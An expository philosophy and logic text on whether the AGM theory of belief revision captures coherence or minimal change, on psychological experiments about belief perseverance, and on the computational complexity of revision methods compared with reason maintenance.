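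## Whether the AGM postulates express coherence at all

Gärdenfors, Doyle and del Val disagree about how the coherence and foundations approaches compare, but all three treat AGM as a version of the coherence approach. Hansson and Olsson reject that assumption. In *Providing foundations for coherentism*, they prove that four theses commonly associated with coherentism are incompatible with representing a belief state as a logically closed set.

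Coherentism in epistemology is the view that a belief is justified only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* lists logical consistency, explanatory relations and other inductive relations as the three usual components of coherence. Only logical consistency appears in the AGM postulates.

### Consequences that support nothing

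The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes that Paris is the capital of France and so, by logical closure, also believes that Paris or Rome is. Coherentists typically claim that all beliefs contribute to the justification of others, but they hardly mean to include the second belief, which the person holds only because of the first. A belief set does not distinguish derived beliefs like this one from the beliefs they are derived from.

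Doyle pointed out that each belief in a logically closed set follows from the others. If that counts as support, even unrelated beliefs, such as one about Paris and one about Oscar's hat, appear closely connected. In *Coherence in Epistemology and Belief Revision* (2006), Hansson concludes that phrases such as "all beliefs support each other" must exclude merely derived beliefs.

Hansson and Olsson suggest that the coherence relevant to justification is the coherence of non-derived beliefs. A coherentist might suspect that this brings foundations back in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a holistic picture that treats basic and derived beliefs alike, as equal members of a web. But non-derived beliefs can still support one another in a circle, because a belief can depend on others without being merely derived. If someone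 infers from wet umbrellas that it is raining, and then explains the umbrellas by the rain, the belief about the rain is not merely derived in the way that "Paris or Rome" is.

### The letter to Buenos Aires

Hansson applies the point to contraction with his own example. He believes that he posted a letter to a colleague in Buenos Aires (p) and that the colleague has read it (c). If he gives up beliefs without acquiring any, he cannot coherently give up p and keep c. He could keep c if he learned that a friend had carried the letter to Argentina, but that would be a new belief.

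AGM allows the incoherent result, since an agent with K = Cn(p ∧ c) who gives up p may end up with Cn(c). With a suitable selection function, the agent gives up c as well. But no selection function prevents the result if the agent gives up c → p, "if the colleague has read the letter, I posted it". This sentence is false in only one interpretation, so Cn(c) is the only remainder of K by c → p, and every AGM contraction of K by c → p must return it. This is perhaps less strange than it sounds, since an agent who really gives up c → p thinks that the letter may have arrived some other way.

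Hansson has a more general argument, which uses contraction by several sentences at once. If the agent gives up every sentence of K that is not in K′, where K′ is any logically closed part of K, then the largest part of K that implies none of those sentences is K′, so the selection function has only one candidate. If AGM contraction always produced coherent results, every logically closed part of K would be coherent, including Cn(c). Hansson calls this a trivialization of coherence.

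### Hansson's conditions on coherent contraction

In place of AGM, Hansson starts with a collection C of logically closed parts of K, which represent the coherent ones. He proposes these conditions:

- K itself is in C.
- Cn(∅) is in C. Having no opinions beyond the tautologies is coherent, "although unproductive".
- If X and Y are in C, so is Cn(X ∪ Y). His beliefs about human evolution and his beliefs about religion should be coherent in combination if each set is coherent and both belong to a coherent K.

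He also considers requiring the intersection of two coherent sets to be coherent. Suppose he believes that his friend Andy has Swedish ancestors on both sides. One coherent part of K contains only the belief about the mother's ancestors, and another only the belief about the father's. Their intersection contains the belief that Andy has Swedish ancestors but neither belief about a particular parent, so the general belief seems unsupported. Closure supplies the support, because it puts "through his mother or through his father" in both parts and therefore in the intersection. So a disjunction that had no use in K can become useful once the agent loses the beliefs that implied it.

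A coherentist contraction must then satisfy four postulates. Its result must be in C, and it must succeed in removing what the agent gives up. The other two need examples:

- **Symmetry.** If exactly the same members of C imply two sentences, the agent must treat them alike. "Christmas Eve is a Friday" and "Christmas Day is a Saturday" stand or fall together, although neither logically implies the other without the calendar.
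- **Weak maximality.** The agent may pass over a larger member of C only because of a competitor. Someone who believes that Annie and Beata are both Mary's daughters, and comes to doubt that Mary has two daughters, may give up both beliefs if the reasons for them were equally strong.

Hansson proves that, when C is finite and each member has a finite description, the operations that satisfy these postulates are exactly those generated by partial meet contraction on a finite belief base. Most of the literature associates this construction with the foundations approach.

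Half of the reason is that each coherent set can be summed up in one sentence, and these sentences can form the base. Whichever of them the agent keeps, the resulting beliefs combine coherent sets, so they are coherent by the third condition. In the letter example, if the coherent sets are K, Cn(p) and Cn(∅), the base is {p ∧ c, p}, apart from the tautology. An agent who gives up c keeps p, but one who gives up p also loses c. AGM would make the second agent keep "if I posted the letter, the colleague has read it", but with this base the agent loses that belief, so recovery fails again. If C must also contain intersections, the matching bases are those that contain the disjunction of any two of their members.

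The argument depends heavily on the third condition, which is more questionable than the example of evolution and religion suggests. "I posted the letter or the colleague has read it" and "if I posted it, the colleague has read it" each seem harmless to believe alone. Together they imply that the colleague has read it (c) and leave open whether I posted it (p), which is the state Hansson calls incoherent. He must therefore say that at least one of the two harmless-looking sets was already incoherent. That is reasonable if people hold such sentences only as consequences of other beliefs, but then the condition presupposes the distinction that belief bases were designed to draw.

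The theorem also takes C as given. Its conditions don't require the members of a coherent set to explain or support one another, and Hansson accepts that representing such relations will take more sophisticated tools. His result is strong evidence against identifying bases with foundationalism, but much weaker evidence about what coherence is.

### Whether AGM minimizes change

Even if AGM doesn't make beliefs cohere at one time, it might make them cohere over time by preserving as many as possible. Rott calls this diachronic coherence. It matters because, as Rott observes, an agent who cared only about synchronic coherence would adopt the best theory that fits the data, whatever they had believed before. Belief change would then just be theory choice.

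In *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision*, Rott attacks two slogans that he and others had often repeated: that AGM agents change their beliefs as little as possible, and that they give up the least entrenched beliefs first. He claims that the theory never followed these slogans, not that agents should behave otherwise.

He proves, against the first, that when φ contradicts K, no two candidate revisions can be ranked by the set of beliefs on which they differ from K. Suppose an agent with K = Cn(r ∧ h) learns that it is not raining. Revising to Cn(¬r) gives up h. Revising to Cn(¬r ∧ h) keeps h but adds ¬r ∧ h, which is in neither K nor Cn(¬r). Neither set of changes includes the other, so both revisions count as minimal.

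The general proof uses the same argument. If ψ is in the candidate K″ but not in K′, then K″ keeps the old belief ¬φ ∨ ψ, which K′ has lost. K″ has also gained φ ∧ ψ, which K′ does not contain.

Counting only the losses leads back to maxichoice revision, which gives the agent an opinion on everything. Counting only lost truths does not help either. Suppose the agent falsely believes that it is raining, then learns that it is not. For any truth ψ that they still don't believe, they have lost the true belief "it is raining or ψ". So unless they come to believe every truth, they lose some truths by correcting an error. These disjunctions are as idle as "Paris or Rome", which suggests that logical closure is again the problem with the measure.

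*Minimal Belief Change and the Pareto Principle* (Schulte 2001) applies a standard test from decision theory, which rejects an option only if another is better in some respect and worse in none. Three postulates characterise the revisions of closed theories that pass this test, and they are weaker than the AGM postulates. Minimality in this sense therefore cannot account for the full strength of the AGM postulates.

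The sprinkler example refutes the second slogan. In this example, h and h → r together imply r, and h is the less entrenched of the two. On learning ¬r, the agent nevertheless keeps h and gives up h → r. This is the right response, since they believed h → r only because they believed r. Rott shows that such a pair exists whenever the input contradicts a belief above the lowest level of K and the agent keeps anything beyond the input's consequences.

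### The revision that forgets everything

When φ contradicts K, the postulates require an agent to preserve little of K. Under full meet revision, the agent is left with only Cn(φ). The operation satisfies all eight postulates because it comes from the faithful ordering that puts every interpretation outside [K] on a single level.

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, uses his own beliefs to explain what is wrong with such an agent. He has beliefs about where his children are, the state of his teeth and a forthcoming election in India. If he learns that he is wrong about where his children are, he shouldn't lose his opinions about the election.

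This agent is never inconsistent, and their responses to different inputs fit together perfectly, so in Rott's terms they have synchronic and dispositional coherence. They also satisfy the two postulates that protect diachronic coherence, because those apply only when φ is consistent with K. An agent can therefore be coherent in this sense and still forget almost everything whenever an input contradicts their beliefs.

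Rott argues that the representation theorems do not show that the AGM postulates express minimal change. The theorems describe every AGM revision as choosing the most plausible or "closest" interpretations, but they cannot add a principle that the postulates lack. The orderings they construct are technical devices until somebody argues that closeness in them means similarity to the agent's old beliefs. AGM also requires the agent to treat tied options equally, and this takes priority over preserving beliefs, which is why the forgetful agent can satisfy the postulates.

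### Parikh's relevance condition

Parikh adds an axiom. A belief set splits if separate beliefs in languages with no basic sentence in common generate it. His axiom P says:

If K = Cn(A, B), where A and B belong to separate languages and φ belongs to the language of A, then revising K by φ changes only the part of K that A generates.

Parikh proves that every belief set has a unique finest splitting, so there is always exactly one most detailed way to divide an agent's beliefs into separate subjects. He also proves that P is compatible with the six basic postulates. His procedure replaces only the parts of the belief set that share subject matter with the input.

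The belief set Cn(r ∧ h) splits into a belief about rain and a belief about the hat. P therefore requires an agent who learns ¬r to keep h, and one who learns ¬h to keep r. This excludes the forgetful revision. It leaves 21 of the 189 functions that satisfy the basic postulates. Of the 13 that satisfy all eight, it leaves the 3 that rank "dry, hat off" last.

Parikh rejects the supplementary postulates, and his procedure violates superexpansion. The input ¬(r ∧ h) involves both compartments, so the agent is left believing only that input. Adding ¬h then leaves them with no opinion about the rain. If they had instead learned ¬h directly, they would still believe that it is raining.

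P seems too strong. It rules out the agent who inferred the hat from the rain and, on seeing a dry street, gives up both beliefs. The conditional r → h does not connect the rain to the hat, because it already follows from h. If someone has an opinion on every basic sentence, their beliefs split into separate subjects, one for each basic sentence, so P treats all their basic beliefs as unrelated.

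Parikh allows the basic sentences to be chosen differently. In his example, his children Vikram and Uma have gone to a film together, and he believes that neither is home. If the basic sentences are "Uma is home" and "both are home or neither is", he will conclude on finding Uma at home that Vikram is back too. If "Vikram is home" replaces the second sentence, P requires him to keep believing that Vikram is out. The axiom gives sensible results if somebody has already chosen basic sentences that reflect which facts depend on which. Dalal's distance method needed the same assumption.

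Repeated revision makes the difficulty worse. Williams and co-authors prove that the Darwiche–Pearl postulates are inconsistent with P, and the rain-and-hat case is enough to produce a conflict. An agent believes that it is raining and Oscar's hat is on (r ∧ h). They learn that exactly one of these is true, and conclude that it is raining and the hat is off. Then they learn that it is not raining. DP3 requires them, clearly rightly, to keep believing that exactly one is true, and so to conclude that the hat is on. P requires them to keep believing that the hat is off, although they had inferred this from the rain.

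Kourousias and Makinson, in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance*, extend the splitting theorem to infinite sets of formulas and show how to modify AGM operations so that they respect relevance. Aravanis (2023) points out that axiom P does not constrain how we revise a belief set that does not split, and proposes a notion of relevance for single sentences instead.

### Coherence as connection

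Parikh protects beliefs by keeping subjects apart. Spohn, in *Two Coherence Principles*, defines coherence as the absence of such separation.

He assumes that an agent has degrees of belief, including conditional ones. A is a reason for B if the agent believes B more firmly given A than given not-A. This differs from the 1983 definition that Gärdenfors considered, because A can support B even if the agent would keep B without A. On this definition, "Paris or Rome is the capital" does count as a reason for "Paris is the capital". Spohn avoids Hansson's problem by looking for reasons in other subjects. Suppose that variables, such as the weather or the state of Oscar's hat, describe everything the agent can think about. The general coherence principle then says:

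For any proposition B about some but not all of the variables, there is a proposition A about the remaining variables that is a reason for B.

The principle exempts propositions that are true or false a priori. An agent who satisfies it is coherent, which means their view of the world does not fall into independent parts.

The two familiar rankings for K = Cn(r ∧ h) differ in coherence if we treat the ranks as degrees. For the agent who thinks that Oscar dresses for the weather, hat on is three ranks more plausible than hat off if it is raining, and one rank less plausible if it is dry, so rain is a reason to believe that the hat is on. For the agent in the sprinkler example, hat on is one rank more plausible than hat off in either weather, so rain is irrelevant. If rain and the hat were the only subjects, the first agent would be coherent and the second would not, although they have the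 same belief set. Coherence in this sense therefore cannot be a property of K. A bare plausibility ordering is not enough either, because the comparison depends on the size of the gaps.

Here P excludes the first agent and allows the second. However, an agent can satisfy both conditions if rain makes them surer of the hat but they would still expect the hat in dry weather.

Spohn's main argument for connection starts from the premise that a rational agent should be able to change their mind about any empirical proposition. They normally do this by acquiring reasons for or against it, but they would have no such way to change their degree of belief in a proposition with no connection to anything else. Perception can still change a belief directly, so Spohn needs a further account of it. The argument shows why an isolated belief is a defect even when it is consistent with everything else, which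 no AGM postulate explains.

In *Making beliefs coherent* (1998), Olsson holds that coherence involves stability as well as consistency, and that an agent can restore it by removing or adding beliefs. Someone who believes that the colleague has read the letter, but that nobody posted it, might add that a friend delivered it. AGM has no operation that looks for such additions. In the thesis *Coherence* (1997), Olsson also finds the coherence interpretation of AGM problematic, and develops an alternative from semi-revision, in which the agent may refuse the input. This makes sense for a coherentist, since AGM's success postulate requires the agent to accept new information however badly it fits with their other beliefs.

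### What a defender can answer

A defender of AGM can reply that Gärdenfors meant something weaker by "coherence" than his critics do. His coherence approach requires only that a belief fit the rest, and AGM meets that requirement. But "fits" then means little more than "is consistent with", so a well-constructed fairy tale also counts as coherent.

In his later book *Against Coherence*, Olsson argues that coherence has no role in acquiring or justifying beliefs, but that incoherence can still lead us to retract them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he concludes that even a high degree of coherence cannot secure a high probability of truth. If he is right, a theory of belief change should specify what to do when beliefs clash rather than try to maximize coherence. AGM does this for contradiction, the most extreme kind of clash. It does not cover Hansson's letter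 example, where the remaining beliefs are consistent but one has lost its only explanation.

The defender can also place the missing coherence in the ordering, as Gärdenfors did with reasons. An agent can rank interpretations by how well they cohere, and an agent with a good ranking will never behave like the forgetful one. This is a fair answer to the complaint that AGM permits incoherent changes, since logic permits many foolish beliefs too. But the coherence then comes from whatever produced the ranking. Spohn notes that formal theorists of belief have never made much use of degrees of justification, the notion that occupies epistemologists. On that view, AGM is neutral between coherentism and foundationalism because it is not a theory of justification.

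## How people change beliefs, and what each method costs to compute

Two arguments for the coherence approach rest on factual claims. Harman and Gärdenfors both held that people do not keep track of the reasons for their beliefs, and Gärdenfors added that doing so would take far more effort than it is worth. Psychologists have run experiments that bear on the first claim. The second can be checked, at least for computers, by working out how long each method takes.

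### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, ran two experiments with 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates. The participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, supposedly as a test of social sensitivity. The experimenters gave them random feedback that they had done well or badly, and later told them so. Participants told they had done well still rated their own ability higher after this debriefing than those told they had done badly. Ross and colleagues found the same effect in observers who had watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing.

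Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, extended the result from opinions about a particular person to a general theory. They asked 70 Stanford undergraduates whether people who like taking risks make better firefighters. Most of the students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. The successful one preferred risky choices in half of the booklets and cautious ones in the other half. These students wrote an explanation of the pattern. Two thirds of them then learned that the experimenters had invented the evidence and that other students had received the opposite pattern. Their beliefs weakened only slightly, and the change was not statistically significant.

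A second experiment, with usable data from 60 students, varied whether they wrote an explanation. Afterwards they estimated how much more often successful firefighters would choose the risky option than unsuccessful ones, in percentage points:

| Condition | Saw cases favouring risk | Saw cases favouring caution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debriefing, no explanation | 54.0 | −57.4 | 111.4 |
| Explanation, then debriefing | 39.0 | −35.3 | 74.3 |
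| Debriefing, no explanation | 39.5 | −14.0 | 53.5 |

Learning that the cases were fictitious should have closed the gap, but it closed about half of it for students who had not written an explanation and about a third for those who had. Each group had only ten members. The effect of writing an explanation could be due to chance on this measure alone, but it was significant when Anderson and colleagues combined three measures.

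### Switching to another reason

These students still knew where their opinion had come from. In interviews afterwards they described the debriefing accurately, and none doubted it, but they thought the invented cases had little to do with whether the theory was true. Many had a story to support the theory, in which a brave firefighter enters a burning building while a timid colleague stands by. Students who had seen the opposite cases had a story in which a careful firefighter weighs the risks while a reckless one rushes in.

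So the experiments show people replacing one reason with another rather than believing without one. Whether the replacement is a good reason depends on where the story came from. If a student believes the story only because of the case studies, the story and the theory support each other, and Doyle's ban on circular arguments requires the student to give up both. If the story rests on what the student already knew about fires, it is an independent but weak reason, because the same knowledge would have supported the opposite theory just as easily.

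Harman's own theory does not justify the students in keeping their beliefs either, because they had just learned that their original reasons were no good. The claim that people forget their reasons has to be supported by cases like the belief that Paris is in France, which these experiments do not test.

Anderson and colleagues are cautious about calling perseverance irrational. Even invented data can lead a person to notice a mechanism they had overlooked or to remember genuine evidence. But this cannot justify the whole pattern, because the two groups' beliefs moved in opposite directions from where they would otherwise have been, and they cannot both have moved toward the truth.

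### When debriefing works

Later studies are more encouraging about people's ability to withdraw a belief. In *What happens after debriefing?*, Greenspan and Loftus (2021) showed 373 students a video of a theft, then asked some of them questions that contained false details, such as a red jacket that was really grey. A week after an ordinary debriefing, some participants still reported the false details. In a second study with 439 people, a debriefing that named and described the false details eliminated the effect. Greenspan and Loftus report that in the 1975 experiments, too, a more detailed debriefing that dealt with the psychological process worked better than just saying that the feedback was random.

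In *Unringing the bell*, 52% of participants came to believe in an event that had never happened, but only 6.8% still believed in it immediately after debriefing. The share with apparent memories of the event fell more slowly, from 13.8% to 11% immediately after debriefing and 6% three days later. *Debriefing works* similarly reports that people could remember fake news stories a week later without believing them. Children may find it harder to reject false memories. In an experiment that Greenspan and Loftus describe, nearly 40% of schoolchildren still strongly endorsed a false memory, of choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO, after being told the truth.

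People seem to hold on to discredited beliefs because of the explanations they have formed for them. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) describes how a causal explanation becomes independent of the claim that prompted it and survives the claim's retraction. The paper compares three remedies in an experiment with 251 people. One of them, having people explain why the opposite might be true, had a medium-sized effect but takes considerable time and mental effort. The evidence is mixed for impressions of other people, and *Did he or didn't he?* discusses a possible reason, which is that retracted information may persist only when it coheres with what else people have heard about the person. If so, coherence helps explain how people hold on to beliefs, though this is coherence in Harman's sense, not that of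 the AGM postulates.

### Testing the postulates on people

*Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning* (Baker, Denny and colleagues, 2020) tested the eight revision postulates on people recruited online, aiming for 30 respondents. Each postulate was presented both as everyday stories and as abstract questions that used letters for sentences. Respondents' answers matched three of the eight postulates in both forms. *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning* (Baker, 2022) split each postulate into a premise and a conclusion and had people judge separately how plausible each was. By that test, people's answers tended to agree with the postulates.

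These results are not enough to conclude that people obey three particular postulates and break the other five. Baker calls the earlier measure, which went by the majority of answers, rudimentary, and the results favoured the postulates more when the method changed. The later method is also flawed, because someone can find a premise and a conclusion plausible without accepting that one requires the other. A postulate covers every belief set and every input, but each story in such a survey tests only one of each. A single clear violation would show that people do not always follow a postulate, but agreement with one story is only weak evidence that they follow it in other cases.

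Other experiments test which beliefs people give up. In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) used types of problem that Elio and Pelletier studied in 1997. In the simplest type, participants accept a rule (people who are worried find it difficult to concentrate) and a fact (a certain person is worried), then learn that this person is concentrating without difficulty. In the first experiment, 62 people explained the conflict in their own words, and 83% of the classifiable explanations implied changing a rule rather than a fact. In the second, 60 people received an explanation from a source described as trustworthy, for example that some worried people have good ways of coping. Of the classifiable revisions, 86% were what Vasileiou and colleagues call non-minimal, mostly changes to a rule.

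They use that label because a rule carries more information than a single fact. But AGM allows giving up the rule. In the rain-and-hat example, someone who believes r and r → h, and then learns ¬h, may drop either belief. The result counts against the advice to treat general laws as more entrenched than individual facts, at least for everyday generalisations, which nearly always have exceptions. People who add an exception to a rule give up fairly little of what they believed, like the agent who still believes that all European swans are white except the one in the trap.

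The third experiment is harder to reconcile with minimal change. Sixty people saw the rule as four separate conditionals about particular cases, along with two facts. In the simplest problems, one conditional and one fact produced the conflict, so changing either was enough, but participants changed 2.14 statements on average. Only two statements were involved in the conflict, so an average above two means that some people changed a statement that had nothing to do with it. If we treat the list as a belief base, this violates relevance, the postulate meant to prevent needless losses from a base.

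The participants' response may still have been sensible, because they had also read an explanation. If good coping strategies can defeat the conditional about one worried person, they cast some doubt on the conditionals about the others. The explanation is an undercutting defeater, and people seem to respond to it as Pollock and Gillies say they should.

None of this tests the success postulate, since Vasileiou and colleagues designed the problems so that participants would accept the new information. In other settings, people often reject new information. In a model that Greenspan and Loftus discuss, a person who is told that a memory is false weighs the quality of the feedback against the strength of the memory, and may give up the memory, defend it or reject the feedback. This is much closer to non-prioritized revision than to AGM revision.

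### Psychology and norms

Doyle concedes that reason maintenance systems match human behaviour poorly, but argues that psychological accuracy need not be the aim. Most researchers in artificial intelligence want a useful mechanism, and people might prefer a program that reasons differently from them if they do better with it than on their own. Doyle also objects to combining the psychological criticism with the economic one. If the aim is to describe people, it does not matter whether another method is more efficient, and a method that is efficient for a machine may be useless to a brain.

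This answers the criticism as it applies to programs. But Harman was writing about what people should do, and it is pointless to demand more of people than they can do. The debriefing studies help show where their limits are. People often keep a belief when told only that the evidence was bad, but they usually give it up when told exactly which belief came from that evidence. So people can trace a belief to its source, although they may need help.

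Defenders of AGM should also be wary of arguing from psychology. Levi defended logical closure by treating belief sets as commitments. A foundations theorist can likewise say that people are committed to giving up beliefs they no longer have any reason to hold, even though they often fail to.

Doyle also replies that a system can record reasons without using them every time, which makes the contrast less sharp. In 1990, he and Michael Wellman designed a version that consults its recorded reasons only when this seems convenient, and so sometimes keeps beliefs that lack a complete supporting argument. Such a system could trace its belief about the rain to a weather report, but keep its belief that Paris is in France without regard to the source.

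### Doyle's comparison of costs

Doyle points out that Gärdenfors gave no analysis of what recording reasons costs and did not compare it with the cost of AGM. Doyle's own estimates are these:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Reasons without out-lists (monotonic) | at worst cubic in the number of beliefs that the reasons mention |
| Reasons with out-lists (non-monotonic) | at most exponential in that number |
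| A fixed entrenchment ranking | at worst exponential in the size of the belief base |

With 100 beliefs, a cubic-time method takes on the order of a million steps, while an exponential-time method whose running time doubles with each added belief takes more than 10³⁰.

The exponential figure for entrenchment arises because Gärdenfors and Makinson store the ranking as a list of dual atoms, the sentences false in exactly one interpretation. The ranks of these sentences determine the rank of every other sentence. The rain-and-hat case has four dual atoms: r ∨ h, h → r, r → h and ¬(r ∧ h). With twenty basic sentences there are 1,048,576, so even reading the list takes exponential time.

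The comparison is flawed. Doyle proposes to make it fair by ignoring the logical structure of beliefs, as a reason maintenance system does. But dual atoms are useful only because an entrenchment ranking conforms to logic, so the figure for entrenchment includes the overhead of logic, unlike the figures for reasons. An agent can also store a ranking more compactly, as a short list of basic beliefs in order of importance.

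Rankings also have to change, and AGM does not specify how, so it is hard to estimate how much computation this takes. Doyle offers an indirect argument. If an entrenchment ranking contains all the information in a set of reasons, as Gärdenfors hoped, then one could revise beliefs from reasons by translating the reasons into a ranking and using the ranking. Leaving aside the time needed for translation, working with rankings therefore cannot be faster than the fastest way of working with reasons, because any method for rankings would also work for reasons once they were translated.

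The argument is a problem for Gärdenfors, who claimed both that rankings make recorded reasons superfluous and that rankings take less computation. He can avoid it by giving up the first claim, which already fails for the two readers of the novel about Cleopatra. Updating a ranking that ignores reasons can take very little computation, but the agent loses information. Moderate revision of a strictly ranked base, for example, only adds one sentence to a list.

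### How hard revision is

Complexity theory gives a more even-handed comparison. It classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time needed to answer them grows with their length:

- **P** contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, such as time proportional to the square or cube of the length.
- **NP** contains those where every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is whether a sentence is satisfiable, meaning true in at least one interpretation. The proof is such an interpretation.
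- **co-NP** contains those where every "no" has a proof of this kind. An example is whether φ implies ψ, where an interpretation that makes φ true and ψ false proves that it does not.
- **Δ₂ᵖ** contains the questions that a computer could answer in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP questions along the way.
- **Π₂ᵖ** contains those where every "no" has a short proof that a computer could check in polynomial time with the same help.

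A question is hard for a class if every question in the class can be quickly translated into that question, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nebel, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob began classifying belief revision this way in the early 1990s, and Paolo Liberatore later studied repeated revision.

Suppose we want to decide whether an agent believes ψ after revising by φ. Almeida and Casals, citing Nebel, call AGM revision co-NP-complete in the worst case. The problem is co-NP-hard because it includes deciding whether φ implies ψ. An agent who starts with no opinions and learns φ ends up with the belief set Cn(φ), which contains ψ exactly when φ implies ψ.

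But revision is also NP-hard. Suppose an agent believes only a basic sentence a and its consequences, and then learns a → χ, where χ does not mention a. If χ is satisfiable, the input is compatible with a, so by vacuity the agent still believes a. If χ is contradictory, the input is equivalent to ¬a, so by success and consistency the agent no longer believes a. Deciding whether the agent still believes a is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether χ is satisfiable. This means that calling revision co-NP-complete understates its difficulty unless NP and co-NP are equal, which few theorists expect. The argument uses only these three postulates, so it holds for every choice of ranking.

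How much harder revision gets depends on the method. With a strictly ranked base, the agent tests consistency once for each basic belief and then tests whether ψ follows, so the problem is in Δ₂ᵖ.

In the database method, the agent consults every maximal subset of the base consistent with the input φ. Deciding whether the agent then believes ψ is Π₂ᵖ-complete. The problem is in Π₂ᵖ because one subset is enough to show that the agent does not believe ψ. A computer with instant answers to NP questions can quickly check that the subset is consistent with φ, that adding any other sentence from the base would make it inconsistent with φ, and that the subset and φ together do not imply ψ.

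The following construction shows that it is hard for the class. E is a sentence about two groups of basic sentences, the x's and the y's. The base contains a, every x, and a rival x′ for every x. The agent learns that exactly one sentence in each pair of rivals is true, and that a → E. Every largest consistent subset contains one sentence from each pair, which settles all the x's. It also contains a exactly when, with the x's settled that way, some choice of truth values for the y's makes E true. The agent therefore still believes a exactly when, for every way of settling the x's, some way of settling the y's makes E true. Deciding whether a "for every … there is …" condition of this kind holds is a standard Π₂ᵖ-complete problem.

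An agent with ties among its basic beliefs thus risks violating subexpansion and is also expected to face a harder computation. Ranking the beliefs strictly helps with both problems. In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) similarly concludes from Nebel's work that choosing one largest consistent subset can be just as rational as finding what all such subsets have in common, and is much simpler.

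### Whether reasons cost too much

Reason maintenance does well by the same standard. Without out-lists, deciding what to believe is in P. With out-lists, deciding whether a legal state exists is in NP, because a proposed state can be checked in polynomial time. The check removes every reason whose out-list contains a believed node, ignores the other out-lists, and tests whether the remaining reasons generate exactly the believed nodes. Finding the legal state closest to the old one can take more work.

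Most of the program's computational advantage comes from leaving out logic. Four basic sentences yield 65,536 sentences that differ in content. A user who wanted the program to respect every logical relation among these would have to supply the reasons for them, and the advantage would disappear. Revising a ranked base also takes less computation if the agent gives up some logic. If the base, the input and the question contain only Horn rules such as "if p and q, then s", every test in the strictly ranked procedure takes polynomial time. A reason without an out-list is a Horn rule, so neither approach has a clear advantage for this simple kind of belief.

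Before an entrenchment-based program can run, somebody also has to combine the grounds for preferring one belief to another into a single ranking. Doyle notes that the usual grounds, such as a belief's specificity, its recency, or the authority of its source, are each incomplete and can conflict. By contrast, a user can simply enter a new reason, because it has the same form as the inference that produced it.

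Gärdenfors's claim about the burden of recording reasons fails for computers. Recording reasons is not especially demanding. Revision is demanding because of logical consistency and closure, which AGM requires and reason maintenance does not. For people, the claim remains untested. Participants in the experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues came up with explanations easily, but producing a reason on request is much less work than remembering thousands of them for years. Gärdenfors may well be right that it is not worth remembering where every belief came from, but that is no argument against remembering the sources of some beliefs, particularly those whose sources might turn out to be unreliable.
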